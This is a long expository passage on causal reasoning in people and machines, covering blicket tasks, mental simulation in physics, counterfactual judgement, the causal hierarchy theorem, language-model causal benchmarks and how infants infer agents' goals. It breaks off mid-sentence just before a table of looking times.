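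The model specifies what a good reasoner would conclude, not the steps, so children need not work through a table like the one above. Their yes-or-no answers are also a coarse test of the model. The model assumes that only blickets set off the machine, and children draw the inference from base rates only if they know something like that rule. That knowledge gives them an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some conclusions when the data leave several open, and helps explain how they learn from three or four trials. In *A theory of causal learning in children* (2004), Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues proposed that children build "causal maps" of this kind, which would also let them work out what their own actions will do. Researchers have since given blicket tasks to language models.

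### Seeing and doing

A barometer reading helps predict the weather, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, tested whether adults make this distinction when they have observed a system but never acted on it.

In one experiment, 48 students read about three substances in the blood of chimpanzees, called sonin, pixin and xanthan. Half learned that pixin was thought to cause both of the others (a common cause). The other half learned that sonin was thought to cause pixin, and pixin to cause xanthan (a chain). Everyone then studied the same records of 20 animals, in which high levels of the three substances usually went together.

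The students then imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have high xanthan. In some questions a doctor merely found that the animals' sonin was high or normal, and in others the doctor raised or lowered it with an injection. The table gives the average estimates, with the correct answers in brackets.

| | Sonin found high | Sonin found normal | Sonin raised | Sonin lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
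| Common cause | 14.8 (16) | 3.3 (4) | 9.0 (10) | 6.3 (10) |
| Chain | 13.7 (16) | 3.1 (4) | 14.0 (16) | 3.1 (4) |

Each cause in the records raised the chance of its effect from 0.1 to 0.9, and half the animals had high pixin. If an animal is found to have high sonin, it probably has high pixin too, so the chance that it has high xanthan is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or about 16 animals in 20. But under the common-cause model, injecting sonin doesn't make high pixin any more likely, so the chance of high xanthan stays at 0.5, or 10 animals in 20. Students with this model answered 9.0, close to that figure, although the records didn't show what an injection would do. Students with the chain model had the same records but answered 14.0, so the students evidently weren't relying only on how often high sonin and high xanthan occurred together.

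The students did worse when the doctor lowered sonin. Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that people found it hard to imagine lowering a level that was already normal. The students had a diagram of the causes, so the experiment shows that people can use a causal model, not that they can discover one. In other research that Waldmann and Hagmayer describe, people's attempts to discover causal structure from data were far from ideal, though somewhat better when they could intervene.

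People also make mistakes that violate the causal Markov condition, a rule of causal graphs. Under this rule, once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects can provide further information about it. For example, if pixin causes both xanthan and sonin, and a chimpanzee is known to have high pixin, its chance of high xanthan is 0.9 whatever its sonin level. In 2005, Bob Rehder and Russell Burnett taught people about invented categories whose features caused one another. People thought an effect was more likely when other effects of the same cause were present, even when they knew the cause was present.

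This may not be a mistake if people have a different graph in mind. For example, someone who suspects that a sick animal's pixin works badly in general should take normal sonin as a sign that xanthan will be normal too. But if researchers can add a hidden cause whenever a judgement breaks the rule, no judgement can count against the claim that people reason with causal graphs. To test that claim, they would need to measure separately whether people believe in the hidden cause.

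### Rough simulations

A graph with four or five variables describes a stack of plates poorly, because what happens to the stack depends on the exact position of each plate. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people judge such scenes by running rough simulations. They credited the idea to Craik and compared the simulations to the physics engine of a video game. Spelke later made the same comparison for infants.

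Their model judges whether a tower of blocks will fall as follows:

1. It takes the position of each block and adds a random error, because vision is imprecise.
2. It adds a small random push, since there might be a breeze or a bump.
3. It applies gravity, friction and collisions over many short time steps, and records what proportion of the blocks fall.
4. It repeats this with new random errors and averages the results.

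Thirteen people saw 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.92. The model fit best when its position errors were about a fifth of a block's shorter side. A simulation with no errors or pushes, which gives the physically correct answer, correlated at only 0.64. One tower was delicately balanced and would actually have stood, but people rated it one of the least stable. The model's predictions also ranked it among the least stable, because almost any small error in the positions brings the tower down.

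Battaglia and colleagues kept the model's numbers the same and asked people a new question, which way each tower would fall. The average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of towers. This is better evidence than a fit to one set of ratings, which can often be achieved by adjusting a model's numbers. The model also predicted people's answers well when some blocks were ten times heavier than others, and when people had to say which colour of block was more likely to fall off a bumped table. Rules based on features such as a tower's height predicted the ratings less well in every experiment.

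Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in each person's answers that people draw on between three and seven simulations to make a judgement.

### What would have happened otherwise

When a footballer deflects a shot into their own net, the attacker is still credited with the goal if the shot was already on target. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues think people judge causes in general this way, by comparing what happened with a simulation of what would have happened without the candidate cause. According to rival "process" theories, people look only at what actually happened, such as whether one ball passed momentum to another.

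Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, in *Eye-tracking causality*, showed people 18 clips in which ball A hit ball B, which then either went through a gate or missed it. Their model gives the probability that A caused the outcome e as

P(A → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(A))

where S is what actually happened in the clip and e′ is the outcome with A taken out. This is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. If B went in but would have gone in anyway, A did not cause it to go in, however hard A hit it.

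Ten people judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A, and another ten judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it from doing so. The model used the first group's answers to predict the second group's, and its predictions correlated with their judgements at 0.92. The causal judgements did not detectably depend on how narrowly B actually went in or missed.

Eye movements gave more direct evidence. Before the balls collided, people making causal judgements directed 23% of their eye movements along the path B would have taken without A, though their question did not mention that possibility. People who had to imagine A's absence directed 22% there, and a third group, who judged how close B came to the middle of the gate, only 6%. People looked along this path more when the imagined outcome was a close call. The model's fit was also best for the people who looked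 there most, though there were only ten of them.

Because these looks came before the collision, people may have been predicting where B would go if A missed, rather than reconsidering what had already happened. Gerstenberg and colleagues argue that this may have been the best way to prepare for the causal question. Later research found signs in people's eye movements that they also simulated alternatives when judging causes in retrospect.

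When people judge causes, they consider more than whether the outcome would have changed. One ball can knock another through a gate that the second ball would have entered anyway, and still affect how it gets there. MIT CSAIL's *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgment* describes an extended model that also accounts for whether the cause changed how the outcome came about and whether it was sufficient for the outcome.

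### Curved tubes and cannonballs

If people run simulations that resemble real physics, some of their errors are surprising. In 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues showed students drawings of curved tubes seen from above and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. Many students drew a curve, but the ball goes straight because the tube is no longer bending its path.

People's errors in physical reasoning may depend partly on how the question is presented. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) note in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* that many such errors may appear only when people get a still picture or a verbal description. Battaglia and colleagues add that most people in the early studies typically answered correctly. Perhaps people simulate when they watch a scene and rely on mistaken theories when they reason about a diagram. If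 so, people could still have a mental physics engine, but it would account for only some of their beliefs about physics.

Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, found that people watching moving scenes can also judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Sixty people watched short clips in which a pink sphere fell towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards it. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. On average, people put the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass at 37.4%, but for the same scenes they put the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass at 44.7%.

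Judging a hit and a landing on the grass to be more likely than a landing on the grass is a conjunction fallacy, because two things cannot both happen more often than one of them does. Someone who ran 100 simulations and counted could not make this error, since every run with both events is also a run with a landing on the grass. Someone who ran a few new simulations for each question might make it by chance, but would make the opposite error about as often. However, 72% of people gave the combined event the higher average rating. A second experiment tried other wordings to rule out that people had misread the question.

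*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* finds that not every physical task produces the conjunction fallacy. But *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people also routinely lose track of which object is which and often predict physical events in the wrong order.

### Leaving out the cannonball

Defenders of simulation reply that it was never supposed to be exact. In *Mind Games*, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017) compare the mind to a game engine, which takes shortcuts to run quickly. Bass and colleagues modeled one possible shortcut, proposing that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant. In their model, people simulate the cannonball if a question is about it, and with some probability s if the question mentions only the sphere.

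Let H be the event that the cannonball hits the sphere, and G the event that the sphere lands on the grass. The judged chances are then

P(H and G) = P(H) × P(G | H)

P(G) = s × [P(H) × P(G | H) + (1 − P(H)) × P(G | no H)] + (1 − s) × P(G | no H)

Suppose the sphere is above the hole, the probability of a hit is 0.8, and the sphere lands on the grass with probability 0.7 after a hit and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of both a hit and a landing on the grass is 0.56. The probability of a landing on the grass, with or without a hit, is 0.58, but someone who leaves out the cannonball half the time will say 0.34, which is less than 0.56, and so commit the fallacy.

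The model predicts that the fallacy will be greatest when the cannonball is heading straight for a sphere above the hole, and will shrink or vanish when the sphere starts above the grass, where it will probably land anyway. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues had used only scenes with the sphere at least partly over the hole. In a preregistered study, Bass and colleagues tested 60 new people on a wider range of scenes and found the predicted pattern, with s as the model's only adjustable number.

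That is a good defence of partial reasoning, but weaker evidence for simulation. Bass and colleagues took P(H), P(G | H) and P(G | no H) from people's own ratings, so the study tested how people combine these chances, not how they estimate them. People who used rules to estimate each chance, and sometimes forgot the cannonball, would produce the same pattern. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* allows that rules could be about as flexible as simulation if they cover general physical behaviour. Leaving out an object also doesn't explain why people get the order of events wrong, since a simulation produces events in order.

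The reply can therefore still be refuted when it specifies what people leave out of their simulations and when. The broader claim, that people simulate approximately, partially and only some of the time, is much harder to refute, because almost any error could be put down to approximation or to not simulating. The model of Bass and colleagues is easier to test because it predicts that if both questions mentioned the cannonball, people would simulate it both times and the fallacy would disappear. If the fallacy persisted, leaving out the cannonball could not explain it.

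## Whether a network can learn causes from its training data

The students in Waldmann and Hagmayer's experiment could predict what an injection would do because they had a diagram of which substance caused which. A network usually has to manage without one. According to a long-standing argument, it therefore cannot learn what causes what:

1. Training data record what happened.
2. Many different causal models could have produced the same record.
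3. A network that learns only to match the record has no way to tell which of those models is right.

Judea Pearl has argued that deep learning systems are "prevented from reasoning about actions, experiments and explanations", whatever objective engineers train them on (quoted in Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*). The mathematics behind his argument is sound, but whether it applies to a particular network depends on what the training data contain and on what the network can do besides learn from them.

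### Two lights on a panel

Suppose a panel has two lights, X and Y. In records of the panel, each light is on half the time, and the two match 90% of the time. So both are on in 45% of the records, both are off in 45%, and each is on alone in 5%.

At least three kinds of wiring would produce these records. X might control Y, with Y copying X nine times in ten. Y might control X in the same way. Or a hidden switch might control both, with X always matching the switch and Y matching it nine times in ten. The wirings differ only in what happens when somebody forces a light on:

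| | Chance that Y is on when X happens to be on | Chance that Y is on when somebody forces X on | Chance that X is on when somebody forces Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X controls Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y controls X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden switch controls both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A network could learn to predict the lights as well as possible without identifying which row is true. More records would only give more precise estimates of the same four percentages.

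The records do rule out some answers. X was already on in half the cases, and forcing it on would have changed nothing in those cases. Y was on in nine-tenths of them, or 45% of the total. Nobody knows how often Y would have been on in the other half, so the probability that Y is on when X is forced on could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the problem is general. One level of Pearl's hierarchy "collapses" into a lower one, in their terms, if every model that agrees with the true model about the lower level also agrees with it about the higher one. If doing collapsed into seeing, records alone would reveal the effect of every intervention. By their causal hierarchy theorem, the levels almost never collapse, meaning that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse.

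Some rival model can always match the observational data of the true model but predict different results from an intervention. If the variables in the true model are correlated, a rival can reproduce the correlations with a single hidden variable that drives all of them. If they are uncorrelated, a rival can include a causal effect that never shows up in the data.

In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of patients get a treatment, half recover, and the two are unrelated. The treatment may do nothing, or it may help only patients who never get it. In the second case, two hidden coin flips determine whether each patient is treated and how they respond. Patients get the treatment only when the coins match. Those whose first coin is heads recover with or without treatment, and the treatment would also cure those with tails followed by heads. Because those patients' coins don't match,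 they never get it, and the records show no benefit. If doctors treated everyone, three-quarters would recover.

Records can even suggest the opposite of the truth. In another invented example, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody did. The drug looks helpful because doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with natural resistance to the disease, and resistant people usually survive anyway.

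The theorem concerns what follows from data at one level without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it does not make causal inference impossible.

### Text and actions as evidence

Most language models are trained on text that contains information about interventions as well as passive observations. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment are still interventional data when somebody reads about them in a paper. If the log for the panel included a technician's notes about forcing each light on, a careful reader could work out which row of the table was true. The text also includes many explicit statements of causal facts, and descriptions of people debugging programs, changing one thing at a time and explaining what happened. Learning causes from such text does not conflict with the theorem, because the data are not purely observational.

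Systems that act can also intervene for themselves, and other systems can learn from recordings of their actions. These recordings can mislead if whatever prompted an action also affected the outcome or was correlated with something that did. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car model that learns to accelerate when the next car moves instead of when the light turns green.

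Their remedy was to add random actions to the demonstrations before training world models on the recordings. Each acting system took a random action with probability σ and otherwise did what an expert would do. As σ rose, the models' errors about the environment fell. When the acting systems later behaved in hostile ways that the recordings had not covered, models trained with more randomness made errors up to a hundred times smaller than those trained with little or none.

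Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether an explicit causal graph, estimated from the data, helped the network. Across 1,240 trained models, more accurate graphs were correlated with better predictions, but only because making the actions more random improved both. At any fixed σ, the correlation disappeared. A graph helped only when the network saw only part of the scene or had to cope with a new layout, and a corrupted graph was worse than no graph. For these tasks, the data needed to contain interventions, but the network did not need a separate component for representing causes. A later section discusses theorems that a system that acts, and copes with enough kinds of change, must have learned a causal model.

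### Learning how to experiment

Even a network that never acts during training can learn how to find out what causes what. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to imitate an expert in a game with five variables and a new causal graph each round. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the results, then used those results to maximize one chosen variable. The network learned only by predicting the expert's actions.

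In the training rounds, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the network on rounds in which D was the main route for influencing E. The network ran the experiments, discovered the link and used it to earn nearly the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, the network learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when those five had never appeared together before.

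The network could not have learned from the training records that D would influence E in the new rounds. It did learn from them a procedure for finding this out, which worked when the network could carry out the experiments but failed when it could only observe during the new rounds. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it contradicts the idea that a system trained on records cannot learn about causes.

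Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The model played a game in which colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and it could alter objects to find out which property mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could then handle a game in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

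These worlds were small and tidy, with no feedback loops, and the training data or prompt included good experiments. The internet also contains many descriptions of experiments, but few are as clean.

### What assumptions can add

Background knowledge can make up for some of the missing experiments. If X always comes on before Y, then Y does not control X. If nothing else is connected to both lights, no hidden switch controls them both. Someone who knows both facts can conclude from the records that forcing X on will turn Y on 90% of the time.

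With three variables, the pattern of correlations can reveal the direction of some arrows. Suppose two unrelated switches, A and C, can each turn on a lamp, B. A and C are uncorrelated overall, but when the lamp is on and A is off, C must be on. If A instead controlled B and B controlled C, then A and C would be correlated, and knowing the state of B would remove the correlation. This kind of inference assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the three and that no effects happen to cancel out. Even then, some graphs can't be told apart, such as A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, which all produce the same pattern. Statisticians call such a set of graphs a Markov equivalence class.

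A network that learns from pixels faces a further difficulty, since nobody has told it what the variables are. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, set out which parts of a causal world model data can settle in this situation. Their example is a robot that sees images of a table with a red block and a blue block. Its model contains a set of possible observations, a set of actions, a hidden state, probabilities that link them, and a utility function that scores outcomes against the robot's goal. The hidden state describes each object and the relations between objects, such as the red block leaning on the blue one. The model predicts the next image x′ from the current image x and an action a:

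P(x′ | x, a) = ∫∫ P(x′ | r′) P(r′ | r, a) P(r | x) dr dr′

From right to left, the model infers the current state r from the image, predicts the state r′ that the action will produce, and turns r′ into an image.

Part of a model is identifiable if all the models that fit the data equally well agree about it. Kori and Russo argue that exact agreement is too strict. One model might keep the red block in slot 1 and the blue block in slot 2, while another does the reverse, and both could make identical predictions. So they ask for agreement up to a permitted relabelling. Drawing mostly on earlier results, each with its own assumptions, they give these limits:

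| Part of the model | What can still differ between models that fit equally well |
|---|---|
| Hidden state as a whole | Its coordinates may be stretched, shifted and mixed together, in any way that can be undone; under stronger assumptions, only their order, scale and zero point can differ |
| Objects | Which slot holds which object |
| Relations between objects | The order of the slots, and the scale and zero point of each relation |
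| Causal graph | The direction of any arrow that the Markov equivalence class leaves open |
| Effects of actions | Only the relabelling of states and actions, if the actions were random or nothing unrecorded influenced both action and outcome |

Most of these differences are harmless. Swapping the slots, for example, doesn't affect the robot's plans as long as "push the object in slot 1" is changed to match. But the direction of a causal arrow matters, because "X controls Y" and "Y controls X" belong to the same equivalence class and yet imply different results when somebody forces X on. A robot can therefore recover the objects on a table as accurately as it needs to and still be wrong about which affects which.

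Kori and Russo assume that the model has access to every relevant common cause, which rules out the hidden switch. They leave algorithms and experiments to future work.

Labels can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) added a module with a learned causal graph to existing world models. During training, they matched the module's coordinates to the simulator's true positions and velocities where these were available. They then tested how often a model ranked the correct future first after a change to the state. In a simulation of three bodies attracting one another, the module raised one model's score from 11% to 41%. They also proved that the method recovers the right graph given unlimited data, perfect training and labels that fix what each coordinate means, so the proof does not cover networks that must discover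 the variables themselves.

### Causal parrots

A language model may correctly say that smoking causes cancer without having worked it out. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjectured that language models answer causal questions correctly by repeating causal facts from their training text. On this view, the models learn correlations between words, and these happen to give the right answers because some of the text is about causes.

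People also learn most causal facts from what others say or write. Few, for example, have tested the effects of smoking themselves. If a model recites a causal fact it learned from text, that is a poor reason to deny that it knows the fact. It is more useful to ask whether the model can also work out the causes in a system that no text describes.

Language models did poorly in early tests of causal reasoning. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that Google's LaMDA did worse on causal reasoning than on any other subject tested, and largely failed to follow the evidence in tasks with a blicket detector. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models' scores dropped sharply on causal questions about material newer than their training data, as expected if they relied on recall. According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), models also scored close to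 chance on a 2025 benchmark of formal counterfactual questions. Models have since improved a great deal, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Language models and blickets

Blicket tasks are a good test of the parrot theory, because a model can't have read which objects in a new game are blickets. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. Under an "any" rule, the machine turned on if at least one blicket was on it, and under an "all" rule it needed both. Counting every possible set of blickets under each rule, there are 32 possibilities with four objects and 512 with eight.

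The models did worse with the "all" rule than with the "any" rule, although a program that always chose the most informative test solved both versions in about the same number of steps. Poor experiments were only part of the reason, because most models still fell short with the "all" rule when GX-Chen and colleagues gave them that program's results. Adults have a similar bias towards "any" rules, but four-year-olds accept an "all" rule when the evidence favours it. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned the bias from text written by adults. Making a model list the possible explanations and eliminate them one by one greatly reduced the bias.

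By the following year the bias had nearly disappeared in the best model tested. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults and six language models choose their own tests in a game with four objects. GPT-5 identified both the rule and the right objects in 22 of 24 games with the "all" rule and 24 of 24 with the "any" rule. Among the adults, 34 of 51 succeeded with "all" and 48 of 51 with "any". In successful games with the "all" rule, GPT-5 used 10 tests on average and the adults used 11. Weaker models still showed the bias. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved every "any" game but only eight of the 24 "all" games.

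Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the top human players, but they defined top players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The game's use of only four objects is a fairer limitation, since GX-Chen and colleagues had found eight objects much harder for models.

Other human biases seem not to have carried over to language models. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on tasks in which two causes could produce the same effect. Learning that one cause was present should then make the other less likely, as in backwards blocking. People made this adjustment too weakly and violated the causal Markov condition, but most of the models showed neither bias. These models seemed to follow the stated rules, while people apparently allowed for unmentioned causes.

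### Open-ended questions

Some causal questions have no single right answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 such questions, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6%. Half of the score came from a rubric for each question. The other half was the share of causal links in an answer that its own text clearly supported, which does not show whether the links are true in the real world. GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same company as GPT-5.5, judged the answers. The low scores may well reflect gaps in the models' explanations, but they are weak evidence about whether the models understand causes.

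### Deciding what to test

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a better test because a hidden causal model determines the right answers. In one part, models request observations or experiments on a system, then answer specific questions about it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 got all 50 basic questions right, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 98%.

In the other part, something has gone wrong in a greenhouse, a data centre or a similar system with about 25 controls. The model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. Chen and colleagues assign the causal role of each control at random, so knowing how real greenhouses work is little help. A repair counts as a success if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. To pass, a model must also give a mostly correct account of the causes.

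GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. The percentage of successful repairs depended heavily on the type of problem:

| Problem | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves the reported result but not the real one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| The records suggest moving a control the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
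| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes both need fixing | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The figures for the two GPT models come from only six systems of each type, with three attempts at each, so small differences mean little. Even so, mistaking correlation for causation does not seem to be the best models' main problem. They often succeeded when the records were misleading, and the two GPT models repaired at least half of the systems that needed two controls together. But all three models nearly always failed when a system had two independent causes or when different subgroups needed different treatment. The best models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right setting or combination. When a model tried a repair that worked, it almost always recommended it.

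GPT-6 Astra was the best at repairs but got only 62% of the basic questions right. This may be partly due to the harness, the software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its actions. The harness used for the basic questions had separate stages for planning, analysis and experiment design. On a harder set of questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with that harness and 77% with a simpler one that let it write code, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the separate stages.

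## How people represent agents

Suppose a cup tips over behind a screen and a person's hand comes round to catch it. A blow explains why the cup tipped over, but not why the hand moved. People explain the hand's movement by what the person heard and wanted. They explain movement this way so readily that they do it even for cardboard shapes.

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". All the others described living beings, mostly people. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who takes refuge in a room. The winner follows and chases her round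 it, but the loser opens the door and escapes with her.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and asked about the shapes' characters and motives. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", and 33 said that the disc went into the house for safety. The shapes were pieces of cardboard without characters or motives, so this agreement must come from how they moved and how people interpreted the movements.

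Part of that interpretation is deciding what starts a movement. When a triangle and the door move together, nothing at that moment shows which is moving the other. Viewers always thought the triangle was moving the door, even when they saw the film backwards and a push became a pull. Heider and Simmel thought this was because the triangles and the disc also move by themselves in the film, while the door never does. Background knowledge matters too. We see a dog running behind a rabbit as chasing it, but a small rabbit running behind a big one as following it.

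### Magnets, wind-up toys and thermostats

Moving without a push is the most obvious mark of an agent, and babies notice it early. In 2009 Yuyan Luo, Lisa Kaufman and Renée Baillargeon showed babies of about five months a box that either started moving by itself or moved only when a hand pushed it. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* recounts that the babies were surprised if the pushed box later reversed direction, stayed still when hit, or hung in mid-air, but not if the self-moving box did the same. They still expected the self-moving box to be solid, and were surprised if either box seemed to pass through an obstacle. They apparently thought of the self-moving box as an object with its own source of power.

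People don't think a wind-up toy wants to get anywhere, even though it too has its own source of power, and babies seem to make a similar distinction. The same article cites several studies in which a simple self-started movement was neither necessary nor sufficient for babies to treat something as having a goal. According to *Mind the Gap*, babies need further cues, such as whether the thing responds to what others do. Faces and limbs also help. In *Infants' rapid learning about self-propelled objects* (Markson and Spelke, 2006), babies saw one wind-up animal move by itself and a hand move another. When both toys later stood still, the babies looked longer at the one that had moved by itself, but this learning was less reliable when the toys had no faces or body parts.

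The second candidate mark of an agent is that it pursues a goal by varied means, which neither magnets nor wind-up toys do. William James pointed out in 1890 that iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and never go round. A wind-up toy that meets a wall keeps marching. A thermostat does slightly better, because it keeps a room at 20 degrees in different weather by running the heating for longer or shorter periods. But it can only switch the heating on and off, so if the boiler breaks, it cannot try something else, such as closing the windows.

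Agents also respond to what they perceive, which may differ from what is there. Iron filings respond directly to a magnet's field, with no internal reading of the magnet's location that could be wrong. A thermostat responds to the temperature of its metal strip, which can differ from the room's temperature if a lamp warms the strip. In this respect, a thermostat is more like a person than iron filings are.

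We could say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder. This predicts what the thermostat will do, but so does the simpler rule that the heating turns on when the metal strip inside the thermostat gets cold. Goals are more useful for predicting something that can reach the same result in many ways, because no short list of rules covers them all. Researchers can therefore test whether babies represent goals by changing the situation so that an agent's earlier movement no longer achieves its goal.

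### The same goal by a new route

In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, six-month-olds watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a ball and a teddy bear. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The babies looked longer when the hand took its old path to the new toy than when it took a new path to the old toy. They did not show this difference when a rod had touched the toy instead of a hand, so they were not just remembering which toy something had touched.

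In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over a block to reach a large circle. They then removed the block, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight across. The babies looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. Other babies, who had watched the same jumps while the block stood out of the way, showed no such preference, so the jump surprised babies only if the block had earlier made it necessary.

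Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe two principles that fit these results. Babies expect agents to act consistently with their goals and other mental states, as in Woodward's experiment, and to act efficiently, as in Gergely's. Liu and Spelke (2017) found that six-month-olds already expect agents to use as little effort as they need to. These expectations may depend partly on experience. Liu (2021) suggests that three-month-olds who have not yet reached for things are unsure whether reaching is an intentional action.

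None of this requires babies to think about minds. Gergely and colleagues proposed that babies take a "teleological stance", in which they relate an action to a goal and to the physical surroundings, but not to the agent's beliefs. If babies know any two of the action, goal and surroundings, they can infer the third.

### Inverse planning

Inferring a goal from an action is a causal inference from an effect to a hidden cause. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do it by running a model of planning in reverse. The model assumes that agents tend to choose the cheapest route to their goal, and the observer asks which goal would make the observed action a sensible one. By Bayes' rule,

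P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. P(action | goal) comes from the model of planning, which requires information about what the agent can do, what each action leads to and how much effort it takes.

Suppose somebody stands in a corridor with a cup at the left end and a book at the right, and each step takes one unit of effort. If the person wants the cup, stepping right first takes two more units than stepping left, because they then have to walk back. People don't always take the easiest route, so the model makes a choice that takes more effort less likely but not impossible. One standard way is to make the probability of each choice proportional to e^(−total effort). The probability of stepping towards the goal is then 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, and the probability of stepping away from it is about 0.12.

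If the cup and the book seemed equally likely at first, then after one step to the left

P(cup | one step left) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

and after a second step to the left

P(cup | two steps left) = 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.98

The surroundings affect how much a step reveals about a person's goal. If a wall blocks the way to the right, so that the only route to the book also starts on the left, a step to the left is equally likely whichever object the person wants. The chance that the person wants the cup then stays at 0.5.

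The inference also depends on whether the observer assumes that goals can change. If the person takes two steps to the left and then one to the right, an observer who assumes a fixed goal treats the last step as cancelling the evidence from one of the earlier steps, and the probability that the person wants the cup falls only to 0.88. If the observer instead assumes a one-in-four chance of switching goals before each new step, that probability falls to 0.26, so the person now probably wants the book.

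Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared these possibilities by showing people animations of an agent moving through simple mazes. In separate experiments, people judged the agent's goal as it moved, judged in retrospect what its goal had been earlier, or predicted what it would do next. One version of the model gave the agent a fixed goal, another let the goal change, and a third allowed goals with stages, such as stopping somewhere on the way. The researchers also tested a simple rule based on the direction of movement. They report that inverse planning predicted people's judgements with "surprising quantitative accuracy", and conclude that people can adopt different ideas of what a goal is.

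A model with enough kinds of goal could explain almost any path, so the researchers included paths for which the versions of the model made different predictions. The mazes were still much simpler than everyday life, with only a few places to go and a full view of the scene. A good match between the model's predictions and people's answers also does not show that people carry out the calculation in this form.

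### What a jump reveals about value

People also judge how much somebody wants a thing from the trouble they take to get it. The "naive utility calculus" extends inverse planning to these judgements. It assumes that an agent chooses the action with the highest utility,

U = R − C

where R is the reward of reaching the goal and C is the cost of getting there. A goal with a reward of 1 and a cost of 2 has a utility of −1, so the agent will leave it alone. One with a reward of 5 and a cost of 3 has a utility of 2 and is worth the effort. An observer who knows the costs can work backwards to the rewards.

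In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether babies judge how much someone values a goal by the effort they make to reach it. An animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but refused to jump a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach a second companion but refused a high one. It reached each companion equally often, but made more effort for the second. Then it stood between them on level ground and chose one.

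The babies looked longer when the character chose the companion for whom it had made less effort. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with steeper ramps and wider trenches in place of higher barriers, using 80 babies in all. These were the average looking times in seconds:

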